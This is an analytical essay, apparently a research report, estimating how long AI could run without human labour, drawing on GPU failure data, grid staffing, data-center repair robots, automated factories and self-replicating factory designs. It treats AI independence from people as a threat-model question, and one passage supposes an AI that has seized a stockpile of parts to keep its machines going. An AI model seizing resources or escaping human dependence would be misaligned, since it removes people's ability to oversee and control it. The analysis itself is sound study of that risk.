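Many failures need only a restart, which software can do without anyone touching the hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites one study in which restarting on the same hardware was enough for 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and another, of 256 GPUs, in which it was enough for 73%.

*DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running a smaller cluster, with 128 old V100 GPUs. Eight of its 58 incidents required a replacement part, which was a CPU in five cases, a network card in two and a GPU in one. The paper reports this as a 6.25% annual failure rate, but the rate for GPUs alone was under 1%. One GPU failure is too few for a reliable estimate, but the replacements suggest that working GPUs may often become unusable because a cheaper part in the same machine has broken.

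Longer records exist for older chips. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes nearly seven years of data on 19,319 GPUs from Titan, an American supercomputer. About 22% of the GPUs had at least one of two kinds of failure, which implies a failure rate of at least 3.5% a year. Most of these first failures were memory errors that a GPU can survive.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, where the vendor had to repair many of the failures.

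The half-lives below treat every recorded event as the permanent loss of one chip, which makes most of them too short.

| Record | Event | Events per chip per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, in *SSH-Net* | First failure of either kind | At least 0.035 | Up to 20 years |
| Meta, in Salpekar and colleagues | Interruption from the GPU's own parts | 0.03 | 21 years |
| Meta, in Salpekar and colleagues | Any interruption, 32,000 GPUs | 0.10 | 6.6 years |
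| *DumpsterCluster* | Any part replaced | 0.06 | 11 years |
| Llama 3, in *From Detection to Recovery* | Any interruption | 0.17 | 4 years |
| IBM, in *ReviveMoE* | Hardware failure | 2–5% a month | 1.1–2.9 years |

A constant failure rate is a simplification, because new hardware often fails more and old hardware eventually wears out. *SIGMA* (2025) reports 5.52 disruptions a day on just over 1,600 newly installed accelerators, or more than one per accelerator per year. Today's chips haven't been around for 20 years, so the longest half-lives in the table are extrapolations.

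How a data center handles failures may matter as much as the failure rate. If one bad GPU puts a server with eight of them out of use, servers fail eight times as often as GPUs, and the 7.7 years falls to less than one. Software that keeps using the other seven avoids most of this loss. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projected that large systems would need 5 to 20% spare capacity to cope with GPU failures. With no repairs and a 9% annual failure rate, a 20% surplus would last about two years.

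Disks are unlikely to be the first limit on how long AI could run without people. They caused 4.4% of the interruptions in Meta's record, and a firmware bug caused an increasing number of those. A model's files can also be copied to many disks.

### Running the grid with very few people

Power would fail much sooner than chips, so it matters how few people could keep it on. The pandemic provided a partial test. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) describes how 37 employees of New York's grid operator lived at its two control centers for eight weeks in spring 2020. They were 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities staff and two caterers. Only seven of them were on duty at a time, for nearly 20 million New Yorkers, according to Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running*.

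At the same ratio of staff to population, about 15,000 people could run control rooms for the whole world, fewer than one in a thousand of the world's electricity workers. But the lockdown crews still got food and supplies from outside, and other people ran the power plants and repaired the lines. The crews also had to manage unusually low demand, which can push voltage too high. If everyone died, demand would probably fall much further, and nobody would be there to respond.

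Other grid operators took similar measures. PJM, which manages transmission lines in the eastern United States, housed a group of dispatchers in a third control room for 11 weeks, according to IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022). PJM's *2020 in Review* reports that about 90% of its staff worked remotely, while crews from its member utilities kept working in the field through tornadoes and hurricanes.

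Power plants also have few people in their control rooms. In Electricity Forum's *America's Electricity is Safe From the Coronavirus*, the head of the New York Power Authority says each plant relies on a handful of specialized operators who would be hard to replace. The authority housed staff on site during the 2003 blackout and Hurricane Sandy.

These cases are good evidence that a small crew can balance a grid for a couple of months, but they are little help in estimating how few people could maintain one. According to the IEA, more than half of all energy workers are in applied technical roles, such as electricians, pipefitters and line workers, and current AI does little to reduce the need for them.

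### How long existing AI could last

If people had some warning, power could last much longer than a day. Una suggests that operators would split the grid into islands, so that one plant's failure didn't shut down others, and cut off whole areas to save electricity. If skilled crews stayed at their posts but fuel deliveries stopped, coal plants would have enough coal for about 45 to 60 days, or six months or more at reduced output. Nuclear plants might run for a year or more before they needed refueling. Hydroelectric plants could run until an essential part failed, so a data center on a grid island with a dam would have the best chance of keeping its power.

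| Assumption | How long existing AI could run |
|---|---|
| All human work stops at once | About a day on most of the grid, plus however long backup fuel lasts; perhaps weeks near a hydroelectric plant |
| Skilled crews run power plants and the grid, but fuel deliveries stop | Days on gas, weeks to months on coal, a year or more on nuclear, possibly longer on hydroelectric power |
| Power and cooling continue, but nobody repairs data centers or makes new chips | Half the chips left after 7.7 years at an assumed 9% failure rate; the records above range from about 1 to 21 years |
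| People or robots also repair data centers, but nobody makes new chips | Longer, until spare parts run out |

The last two rows assume that somebody or something else maintains the power supply, so they don't describe what AI could do alone today. If all human work stopped now, most AI would probably go offline within days for lack of electricity, even though millions of chips would still work.

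## What would machines have to do to keep data centers and power plants running?

Keeping existing AI online is upkeep, the easiest of the three kinds of work that self-sufficient AI would have to do. In a debate with Lee, Cotra wished for a map of the whole AI production stack that showed what people and robots each do at every step. The table below is a very rough version of that map. For each of six stages, it gives a test that an outsider could check from door logs, electricity meters and delivery records.

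| Stage | Test |
|---|---|
| 1. Data center upkeep | A large AI data center runs for a year with nobody entering, and keeps at least 90% of its computing capacity |
| 2. Power | Its power supply runs for the same year without human work, including repairs and the production and delivery of fuel |
| 3. Construction | Machines build a new data center, and a power plant for it, with nobody on site |
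| 4. Robots | Machines make and repair the robots that do all this |
| 5. Older chips | Machines make working chips of an older generation |
| 6. Leading chips | Machines make the best AI chips, along with the tools and materials for making them |

The 90% is arbitrary, but without some threshold a building full of dead servers could pass.

This order assumes that work gets harder as it involves more kinds of tasks and more suppliers, which could be wrong. Replacing a cable takes one robot and a spare cable, while making the chips inside the cable's connectors takes a fab. But some of the stages could easily swap places. Building a solar farm means driving thousands of nearly identical steel piles, whereas a repair crew has to deal with whatever breaks, so stage 3 might come before stage 1 or 2. Factories are more orderly than building sites, which could put stage 4 ahead of stage 3. Fabs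 are already highly automated, and an old one might run without people before a data center does, because technicians' wages are tiny compared with the cost of a data center's chips, so there is little reason to replace the last few. If Cotra is right about general-purpose robots, machines could reach several stages at almost the same time.

Passing the tests one at a time is also weaker evidence than passing them together. A data center that sends its robots out for people to repair could pass the first test and still depend on those people. Adequacy in AI production, as Planned Obsolescence defines it, would require machines to manage several of these stages at once, with no people involved in any of them.

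### Could a data center pass without repairs?

The first test might not require any robots. At the 9% annual failure rate assumed earlier, about 91% of the chips (e^(−0.09)) would still work after a year, which is just enough to pass. But if each failure took out a whole server of eight GPUs, only 49% (e^(−0.72)) would still work, too few to pass.

Microsoft has already run a small data center for two years with nobody able to get in and repair it. In 2018, its Project Natick lowered 864 servers in a sealed container to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland. Microsoft reported that they failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. The dry nitrogen filling the container may have helped. But the container got its electricity from shore, and its servers were much simpler than today's AI servers, which run hotter and depend on huge numbers of optical links.

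Most faults in a large AI data center reduce its capacity only slightly. If robots could fix three-quarters of the failed chips, the share of chips lost in a year would fall from about 9% to about 2%, so even fairly clumsy robots would help a lot. Other faults, such as a burst coolant pipe or a fire in the electrical room, can shut down the whole building. If there were 20 of these in a year, robots that handled each one correctly 99% of the time would have an 82% chance of getting through all 20, but robots that succeeded 76% of the time would have only a 0.4% chance. Spare pumps, automatic valves and separate cooling loops reduce the number of faults this serious, and may be a better investment than more capable robots.

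### Robots for cables and optical links

The physical work in a data center includes restarting machines, swapping disks and servers, cleaning and replacing optical links, fixing coolant leaks, and keeping filters and floors clean. Robotics researchers have focused most on optical links. Each end of a link has a transceiver, a small plug-in device that converts electrical signals into light and back. Dirt on the end of a fiber can make the link fail or work only some of the time.

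Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe how technicians in Microsoft's data centers usually deal with a bad link:

1. Pull out the transceiver, wait a few seconds and push it back in. This restarts it and can improve the electrical contact.
2. If the link fails again, clean the transceiver and the end of the fiber.
3. If cleaning doesn't help, replace the transceiver, and then the cable.
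4. As a last resort, replace the network card or switch.

A repair typically takes days, or hours if it is urgent. Much of that time is spent waiting for a technician, and Hong and colleagues think robots could shorten the repair to minutes. They built one robot that pushes between cables to grip a transceiver and another that separates the fiber, inspects it, cleans it and reassembles everything. Together, the robots finish the cleaning in a few minutes. Inspecting an eight-fiber cable takes under 30 seconds, which is faster than a well-trained person can do it. But if the robot can't get a part clean enough, it requests human help. The prototypes also didn't lay new cable, which step 3 often requires.

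The same paper adapts the scale used for self-driving cars to data centers. At level 0 technicians do everything, and at level 1 they operate machines that help them. At level 2 robots do specialized tasks under supervision or remote control, and at level 3 they complete whole tasks with little supervision. At level 4 they make every repair in the building unsupervised. Hong and colleagues were mainly working on levels 1 and 2, and they considered a fully self-maintaining data center "many years away", though they expected the higher levels to be easier after level 2. Waymo's experience is a reason to doubt this, because the rare cases that remained after it reached 99% reliability took the longest to solve.

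Microsoft's robots have since taken on more of the job. *CRAFT*, a page about the company's robotics team, describes a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch for GB200s, recent Nvidia AI hardware. The page mentions a "high success rate" but gives no number. In other experiments, one arm parted the cables with a chopstick-like tool while a second arm inserted a transceiver into the cleared port.

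In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026), He, Laufer and colleagues, all at the chipmaker Analog Devices, trained a robot arm to unplug a fiber connector, brush it on a cleaning pad and plug it back in. A person demonstrated each phase about 100 times by remote control. The best version succeeded 76% of the time over 48 trials, compared with 36% for a version with only one camera. If attempts were independent, the robot would succeed within two tries 94% of the time and within three about 99%, but a failed attempt can bend a pin or leave the connector somewhere awkward. They also tested the robot in the easiest setting, with all the neighboring ports empty. They chose this setting partly because the two-fingered gripper couldn't work cleanly among tightly packed cables like those in a real rack.

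*OV-PEAR* (2026) tested a robot on connectors it had no prior model of. The robot grasped them 99.67% of the time but had more trouble lining them up, completing 84% of the assemblies overall and 95% for RJ45, the plug on an ordinary network cable. Insertion became unreliable when the robot misjudged the connector's initial position by more than about 5 millimeters or its angle by more than 3 degrees.

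### Meta's trials

The best evidence on robots in working data centers comes from Meta, which hadn't announced its trials when WIRED reported on them in August 2026. *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (Bai, 2026) reports that the robots already in service include a simple mechanical finger that presses a computer's power button on remote command. Meta also uses autonomous vehicles to carry heavy racks.

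The trials involve harder jobs. tbreak reports that Meta has been testing two robots from Watney Robotics, each with two arms, on cabling in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. In Ohio, machines from ABB push loose components back into place, and Meta is testing another arm that switches servers off and on. The robots are slower than technicians, stop to recharge, have trouble with cables on the floor, and need people to open doors and guide them between buildings. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* adds that they work under supervision.

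One Meta technician guessed that a successful robot could take over up to 80% of some people's work, though the product doesn't work yet. At 80%, one of those workers could do what five do now, but somebody would still have to enter the building.

Leaks show a similar gap between noticing a problem and fixing it. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot, can detect puddles, hot equipment and odd noises. Jacobs's *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* describes a team of Spots that patrols a Utah data center owned by Novva and alerts the staff to anything unusual. The staff then make the repairs. A robot that could find a leaking hose, close the right valves, replace the hose and dry the electronics would need dexterous hands, and Spot usually has no hands.

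### Changing the building instead of the robot

Much of this work is hard for machines because people designed the equipment for people. Hong and colleagues count tens of transceiver designs in large data centers, with different shapes, materials and stiffness where a hand would grip them. They suggest standardizing the parts. In his debate with Cotra, Lee allowed that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, perhaps with bigger knobs.

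Some companies have started designing data center hardware for robots. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, has shown a server rack without cables, which would let robots install servers and replace faulty modules, according to ServerNews' *SoftBank готовится отправить роботов строить дата-центры*. Microsoft went further with Project Silica, which stores data on glass. It designed a prototype library from the start for small robots that carry the glass between the machines that write and read it.

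People disagree about whether the robots should look like humans. Bai quotes Paul Golding of Analog Devices, who says more and more customers want humanoids to run their data centers, partly because the rooms could then be dark and hotter. Hong and colleagues think humanoids suit few of the tasks, because racks can be about 2.3 meters tall and fingers often don't fit between the cables. They prefer many small robots that share parts, which would also make the robots easier to repair. They worry that if the robots are hard to repair, today's data center technicians will become robot technicians. Needing human technicians is a serious problem for the first test, because the robots must either last a year or fix each other.

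New buildings are therefore likely to run without people before old ones do. This matters for the forecast dates because a company could open such a data center while most of the world's AI chips were still in buildings that need people.

### What would an unattended year require of a power plant?

Power companies have made far more progress on operating plants remotely than on repairing them without people on site, and they still send someone to the plant when a bearing wears out. A person in a distant control room can start a turbine, open a breaker or change a plant's output. Software could take over much of that job, even without advanced AI.

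| Source | Remote operation today | Physical work in a typical year | Fuel for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with batteries | Common | Replacing failed inverters, fuses and fans; cutting plants; cleaning panels in dusty places | None |
| Hydropower | Common | Clearing debris from water intakes; servicing oil and cooling systems; inspecting the dam | Water, which a drought can reduce |
| Gas | Common for small plants and those that run only at peak times | Changing filters and worn parts; inspecting the turbine | A constant supply from wells, processing plants and pipelines |
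| Nuclear | Rare, since regulators generally require operators on site | Testing and repairing pumps, valves and backup generators | Usually already in the reactor |

Solar power with batteries looks like the best candidate for a power source that machines could keep running without humans. It needs no fuel, and most of its failures are small. Communications satellites run on solar panels and batteries for around 15 years without physical maintenance, although they use only kilowatts, while a large data center uses hundreds of megawatts.

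Suppose a data center needs a constant 100 megawatts, and solar panels at a sunny site average 25% of their rated output. The site then needs at least 400 megawatts of panels, plus 1,600 megawatt-hours of batteries to cover 16 hours without useful sun. If it has 100 inverters, which convert the panels' current into the kind the grid uses, and 5% fail during the year, about 95 will be left at the end. A builder could cover that loss by installing 10% more than necessary. Cloudy weeks are a bigger problem, but a data center, unlike a hospital, can pause most of its work. The worst risk is probably a battery fire that spreads.

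A gas plant has fewer, larger machines, so each fault removes more of its capacity. If a turbine has a 20% chance of a fault that year that needs physical repair, a site with one turbine has a 20% chance of losing power. With three turbines, each able to carry the full load, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8% if the failures are independent, which they aren't if one pipeline feeds all three. A turbine that runs continuously accumulates 8,760 hours in a year. Manufacturers schedule the first internal inspection after about 8,000 to 24,000 hours, depending on the model, so a new turbine might get through the year without one. Fuel is a larger difficulty, because the second test also covers the wells and pipeline compressors, which people maintain too.

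Hydroelectric plants come close to running themselves. Many have no staff on site most days, and the river supplies their water without fuel deliveries. The water also carries branches and silt that clog the intakes. Some plants clear the debris with automatic rakes, so at a favorable site fairly simple robots might be able to do the remaining work. But suitable rivers are limited, and AI companies have mostly built elsewhere.

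Most nuclear reactors go 18 to 24 months between refuelings, so they could run for a year without new fuel. But a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and its owners can't accept even a small chance that the cooling equipment fails with nobody there. Refueling also requires hundreds of extra workers. A nuclear plant might be physically able to run unattended for a year long before any regulator allowed it to try.

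All of this assumes that the data center has its own power supply. If it draws on the public grid, the second test also covers thousands of miles of lines, and Una's estimate of a day without grid operators applies. Private supplies are becoming more common, mainly because grid connections are slow to get. They make the second test easier to pass at one site, but the grid remains just as dependent on people.

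### Robots that build solar farms and data centers

Construction robots have been in commercial use longer than repair robots, mostly on narrow jobs. Thibault (2026) writes in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* that small machines doing repetitive tasks have had the most success so far, but that this is beginning to change.

Built Robotics, an American company, makes some of the largest machines, which drive the steel piles that hold up solar panels. At the product's launch, the company estimated that one machine with a two-person crew could install 300 piles a day, compared with about 100 for a conventional team (pv magazine, 2023). By September 2025 the robots had worked on five projects for the solar builder Blattner, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction* (2025).

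*Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) reports that ten of Built's robots drive nearly 1,000 piles a day at a solar farm for Hyperion, a giant data center that Meta is building in Louisiana. That is about 100 per robot, a third of the launch estimate and no more than a conventional team drives. If the robots work in pairs, as some of Built's do, the rate is about 200 per pair. These figures are useful for estimating a construction schedule, but they aren't a fair test of the robots' top speed, because soil, weather and site layout also affect the rate.

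Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that the site's computing equipment will use 1,632 MW in early 2028. Supplying all of that with solar, which Meta doesn't plan to do, would take about 6,500 MW of panels at the same 25% average output. At an illustrative 150 piles per megawatt, those panels would need nearly a million piles, which the ten machines would take about two years and eight months to install. A company that could afford a hundred machines could finish sooner, so piling alone probably wouldn't hold it up.

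Robots already do some of the work of building solar farms, but the remaining jobs might limit how much labor they save. Built's chief executive told theCUBE that a customer's study found its robots doubled the number of piles installed per hour of labor. The machines also dig trenches for cables, but people still have to mount the panels, connect the wires and test everything. If piling and trenching took 20% of the labor on a solar farm, doubling productivity in both would save 10% of the total, and fully automating both would still leave 80%. Tomorrow's World Today notes that trained operators manage the piling robots, so even piling isn't fully automated. Robots that place panels, such as Maximo, which the power company AES has used at its own sites, also work as part of a human crew.

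Data centers are harder to build than solar farms because they combine earthmoving and concrete with a lot of indoor pipework and wiring. Investors are funding automation of the earthmoving. In August 2026 SoftBank put $200 million into Gravis Robotics, a Swiss company whose software lets ordinary excavators work without a driver (ServerNews, *SoftBank дала $200 млн на ускорение оснащения экскаваторов автономным ИИ-управлением*, 2026). *Kajima rolls out autonomous mobile robots powered by physical AI* (Hải Ninh, 2026) describes full-scale use of autonomous robots on the sites of Kajima, a Japanese builder. Neither announcement includes a measure of how much human labor the machines replace, which we would need to judge progress on stage 3.

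### Dates and targets

Few companies have set dates that correspond to these tests. Most of their targets are for a number of robots or a sum of money.

| Stage | Target or forecast | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hong and colleagues, 2024: a fully self-maintaining data center is many years away | No date given; not reached |
| 1 | Hyperscale Data: first 30 humanoids for its Michigan data center in the third quarter of 2026, and 143 in all | Quarter over; delivery unconfirmed |
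| 2 | No prominent target for a year without human repairs | – |
| 3 | Built Robotics, 2023: 300 piles a day per machine with a crew of two | About 100 per machine at the Hyperion solar farm |
| 3 | SoftBank: list Roze AI, a planned company that would build data centers with robots, on the stock market in the second half of 2026 | Unconfirmed |

ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД* explains that Hyperscale Data's first 30 robots will go to a training laboratory in its data center, where they will learn alongside people. The company is paying $13.4 million for all 143 robots, or about $94,000 each. Although its target sounds closest to stage 1, the data center would still need its staff even if every robot arrived on time. Roze AI's target is even weaker evidence, because a company can sell shares long before its robots can build anything.

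Cotra didn't date each stage separately, but her forecast for self-sufficient AI implies a minimum probability for each one. Self-sufficient AI built on today's kind of hardware would have to be able to pass all six tests, so AI must be at least as likely to pass any one of them by a given date as to pass them all. If self-sufficiency has a better than even chance by early 2036, a data center and its power supply should have at least that chance of running without people by then, unless AI becomes self-sufficient through the biological machines she also considers. Lee's forecast of a less than 10% chance of self-sufficiency by 2046 doesn't imply that every stage is that unlikely. He could still expect the first three stages within 15 years if he expects robots or chips to take far longer.

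## What do unattended factories and robots that build robots show?

Robots in Japan have helped to make other robots since at least 2001, and several companies now say that their humanoids do so or soon will. Most of the plants involved are at best lights-out factories, which run wholly or partly with nobody inside for some period. They don't by themselves show that stage 4 (machines that make and repair the robots) is close. How much they do show depends on how long that period is, what people do before and after it, and where the parts come from.

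### FANUC

The standard example is FANUC, a company near Mount Fuji that makes industrial robots and machine tool controllers. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) cites an estimate that robots at its plant build 50 robots every 24 hours and that the plant can run unattended for up to 30 days.

The 30-day figure is old; the trade publication RCR Wireless attributes it to a 2003 CNN article. *Direct input and output system* (Kusuda, 2008) also describes a 720-hour (30-day) system, based on an interview with the man who created its material handling. The trade magazine Assembly puts the limit at 600 hours (25 days) and adds that people are there for routine maintenance and in case of problems. "Untended" may therefore mean that nobody assembles anything or moves parts, while people are still in the building.

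FANUC's own *Introduction of Factories* is more modest. It claims unmanned operation "for long hours, including nights and weekends", and only for machining parts. A weekend from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday lasts 62 hours, about a tenth of the time that Assembly gives. Finished robots travel to a test area and are tested automatically. Robots also do every step in making servo amplifiers, which control the power to a robot's motors. But in the plants that make FANUC's other machines, workers still assemble spindles and heavy parts alongside robots designed to work safely next to people.

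Kusuda argues that most reports on FANUC credit the intelligent robots and overlook the material handling, without which the plant couldn't have run unmanned. An unattended machine tool stops when it runs out of metal, however sophisticated it is. Machine Design describes how Fabco-Air, a Florida maker of pneumatic parts, also relies on a supply of material to run its lathes all night and all weekend. Staff set up and test each job during the day, and a magazine holds enough bar stock to last until they return. If a machine stops, the operator gets a message on a phone app and decides whether to drive in.

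Runs like these are weak evidence about whether a factory could operate unattended for a year. Suppose a factory has a 90% chance of getting through any 30 days without needing a person. A year contains about 12.2 such periods, so the factory's chance of getting through the year is 0.9^12.2, or 28%. To have a 90% chance for the year, it would need a 99.1% chance for each 30 days. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the machines don't wear out and that somebody or something keeps delivering material.

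FANUC makes an unusually large share of its own parts. It lists plants for motors, amplifiers, controllers, castings, pressed parts, cabinets and motor sensors, but none for chips, bearings, magnets or steel. A FANUC manager told Machine Design that robots were "assembling the computer boards", but assembling boards is very different from making the chips on them.

### Xiaomi's phone factory

Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing shows how much human work can remain in a factory that its owner calls automated, although its products can't help to build anything. New Atlas quotes the chief executive, Lei Jun: "100% of the key processes are automated." SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* reports the company's figure that 81% of the whole production line is automated, and notes that people still supervise and maintain the machines. Huy Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi’s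 near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, adds that workers load components into the machines that mount them on circuit boards, and move finished phones to the packaging equipment.

The factory has 11 lines that run around the clock, but Xiaomi hasn't published how long they can go without anyone touching them. People load the components, so the lines presumably can't run unattended for longer than it takes to empty the feeders.

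Xiaomi told Huy Duc that it had developed and made 96.8% of the hardware itself, apparently meaning the factory's equipment. The phone lines didn't make that equipment and couldn't make more of it, so the figure doesn't show that the factory can reproduce itself.

The production speeds are also hard to interpret. A factory that made one phone every six seconds without stopping would produce 5.3 million a year, but Huy Duc gives the capacity as more than 10 million. That requires a phone about every three seconds, which is the figure in New Atlas. Both figures are intervals between finished phones across all 11 lines, and a factory full of people could match them.

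### Automation that companies scaled back

General Motors tried to go further in the 1980s. Its Vanguard plant in Saginaw, Michigan, began making axles in 1986 with more than 50 robots, and Assembly reports that GM planned for 42 hourly workers over two shifts and none on the third. In tests the following year, the plant could switch between axle designs in under ten minutes. It supplied axles for production vehicles from 1988, but it never ran without people as planned, and GM closed it in 1992.

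Other companies' attempts at automation failed for more specific reasons. IBM built a lights-out plant in Texas to assemble keyboards, but its fixed tooling couldn't handle variations in the product. Steve Jobs boasted that machines did more than 90% of the assembly at Apple's Macintosh factory, which opened in 1984 and closed in 1992. Jim Smith, a manufacturing consultant who had argued with Jobs about the plan, told Assembly magazine that the plant couldn't adjust as components got smaller. Tesla replaced some of the robots at its car factory with people, and Elon Musk admitted that "excessive automation" had been a mistake.

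General Electric had more success automating light bulb production. Its lines in Virginia made over 10,000 bulbs an hour, and people only maintained the machines. But light bulbs are simple and hardly change from year to year, unlike humanoid robots in 2026.

Cost also discouraged companies from automating fully. Enno de Boer of the consultancy McKinsey told Assembly that removing the last 30% of human operators is inherently expensive. This supports Lee's prediction that businesses will stop just short of full automation, but it is evidence about profits at the time and doesn't show that removing those operators was technically impossible.

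### Humanoids that help build humanoids

UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, opened a factory in Liuzhou on September 12, 2026, and presents it as a place where robots build robots. *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports that two of its Cruzr models work with human operators to unstack goods, stack them on pallets, load them and carry them. This is mostly warehouse work. *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026) lists collaborative robots, driverless vehicles, rotating workbenches and power-assisted manipulators for final assembly. Such manipulators usually take the weight of a heavy part while a person guides it into place.

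Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* reports that no humanoid there assembles another from start to finish, and that people and specialized machines still do much of the precision work. Mixnews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) notes that UBTech hasn't disclosed what share of the work its robots do on their own. Most of this reporting relies on the company or on Chinese state media, so outsiders can't yet check even the modest version of the claim.

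UBTech's targets also suggest that its factory would run ordinary working hours. At one robot every ten minutes, it would need 1,667 hours, or 208 eight-hour days, to make 10,000 robots. Running day and night at that pace, it would make more than 50,000 a year.

Figure, an American company, made a similar promise earlier. In *BotQ*, its 2025 announcement of a new factory, it said that its humanoids would help build other humanoids that year, including by carrying material between stations. In April 2026 Figure reported that the factory had reached a rate of one robot an hour, using more than 150 workstations. It said the new robots were going to research, data collection, housework and commercial projects, but didn't mention its own assembly line. Some robots may work there, but Figure would have good reason to advertise it if they did.

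Figure also reported that just over 80% of its robots passed the final tests on the first attempt. That is respectable for a new product, but up to one robot in five had a fault that a person or machine had to find and fix. Figure's hundreds of outside suppliers make many of the parts.

BMW has provided some independent evidence about Figure's robots, which worked at its plant in South Carolina. Figure's chief executive had described their work there in grand terms, but BMW told Fortune (2025) that a single robot was doing one limited chore. In a later, more favorable report summarized by Mixnews, BMW said that Figure 02 helped produce more than 30,000 cars over ten months of 2025 by picking up metal parts and placing them for welding. Both accounts can be true, because a robot that does one small job on every car contributes to all of them.

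Apptronik, a Texas company, is at an earlier stage. Automation World's *Jabil to Deploy Apptronik’s Robots in its Manufacturing Operations* describes Apptronik's plan for its Apollo humanoids to work at Jabil, a contract manufacturer, on the lines that will eventually make Apollos. They would start with simple jobs such as sorting, inspection, delivering parts and building small sub-assemblies. Apollos already help people build Mercedes cars, according to NASA's *Humanoid Robots Assist Assembly Lines* (2026). Tesla was still installing the first production lines for its Optimus humanoid at the time of a 2026 filing cited in Sacra's *Vertical Integration Drives Humanoid Advantage*, so Optimus could not yet have been building copies of itself in volume.

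So far, humanoids in factories mainly carry, sort and place things. FANUC's bolted-down robot arms do far more of the work of building robots.

### Why the last percent matters

Closure is the share of its own parts and inputs that a production system can make for itself. Suppose a system makes a share c of each copy of itself and has to import the rest, 1 − c. If it has a stock of imports worth S complete copies, the number of copies it can make in all is

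N = S / (1 − c).

The table uses a stock worth 100 copies. Purely for illustration, the last column starts with one system and doubles the number every year.

| Closure (c) | Imported share of each copy | Copies the stock allows | Years until it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 16.6 |
| 1 | None | No limit from imports | Never |

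Going from 90% to 99% closure allows ten times as many copies, but it might take decades of engineering because the remaining parts are likely to be the hardest to make. A population that doubles every year would use up that tenfold increase in 3.3 years, and only full closure removes the limit on the number of copies.

A population of machines that isn't growing needs fewer imported parts than one that is. If 1,000 machines each last ten years, 100 must be replaced each year. At 90% closure, those replacements use imported parts worth ten machines a year, so the same stock lasts ten years. At 99%, it lasts a century, if the parts don't deteriorate in storage. An AI that had seized a large stockpile might therefore maintain its machine population without being self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, and the physical-barrier argument would fail for as long as the parts last.

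The formula also assumes that the stock contains the right mix of parts. In practice, the part that runs out first limits how many robots can be built. If each robot needs two processors and 40 bearings, a stock of 2,000 processors and 4,000 bearings is enough for 100 robots, with 1,800 processors left over.

A high percentage can also mislead because it depends on what we measure. The chips in a 70-kilogram robot probably weigh less than 700 grams, or 1% of its mass, so a factory could make 99% of the robot by mass and still depend completely on a chip fab. The chips would be a larger share of the cost, and a still larger share of the distinct manufacturing steps.

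### Parts, energy and information

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group including Robert Freitas designed a factory for the Moon that would build copies of itself. The group divided closure into matter, energy and information. For parts, it also asked whether the system could make every kind, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A factory that could make every kind of bearing, but only half as many as it needed, would pass the first test but fail the second.

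Energy closure means the system produces its own power and can build the equipment that produces it. FANUC's factories fail this test, as does almost any factory on a public grid. A plant with its own solar panels would still fail if it couldn't make more panels.

Information closure means that a system has the designs, instructions and control it needs without outside help. The system isn't closed if people have to diagnose faults or rewrite programs, even remotely. At Fabco-Air, for example, machines make the parts overnight, but a person sets up each job and decides what to do when something unexpected happens.

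AI contributes most directly to information closure. An AI that could plan production, write robot programs and diagnose faults might take over nearly all of these tasks while every chip and bearing still came from elsewhere. It could also help supply parts by running the factories that make them, but only if it had access to those factories.

### NASA's lunar factory and later designs

NASA's proposed lunar factory would have grown from a "seed" of about 100 tonnes of equipment, including mining machines, chemical processing plants, workshops and assembly robots. The seed was meant to produce its own mass in about a year, using lunar soil and sunlight. Nobody built it, so the one-year figure is a design target rather than a measured replication time.

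The group aimed for full closure eventually, but thought it might be practical to ship computer chips from Earth at first. It also cited earlier studies of space manufacturing that had considered 90 to 96% closure achievable, though for factories that didn't have to reproduce, which is an easier problem. The remaining 4 to 10% consisted of "vitamins", light but hard-to-make items such as electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Each copy of a 100-tonne factory would therefore need 4 to 10 tonnes from Earth, so the factory could multiply only as long as people there kept launching supplies.

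Later designs started less ambitiously. In 2013 Philip Metzger and his colleagues at NASA proposed landing much simpler machines that people would operate from Earth. The machines would make a growing share of their own replacements, moving toward full closure and autonomy over about 20 years. In the team's model, the project needed as little as 12 tonnes from Earth and ended with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. The main change from earlier designs was that the first generation only had to make something useful for a slightly more capable second generation, rather than copy itself.

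In 2020, Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein proposed a small space probe that could reproduce about 70% of its own mass. It would carry chips and other complex electronics because they were too hard to make on the way. Their figure is lower than the 90 to 96% from four decades earlier, but it applies to a much smaller system with less room for specialized machines.

One partly self-copying machine, the RepRap 3D printer, has spread widely. Adrian Bowyer started developing it at the University of Bath in 2005, and it can print many of the plastic parts for another RepRap. Users buy the motors, electronics and metal rods, and assemble the printer by hand. Thousands of people did this because they wanted printers and could buy the other parts from shops.

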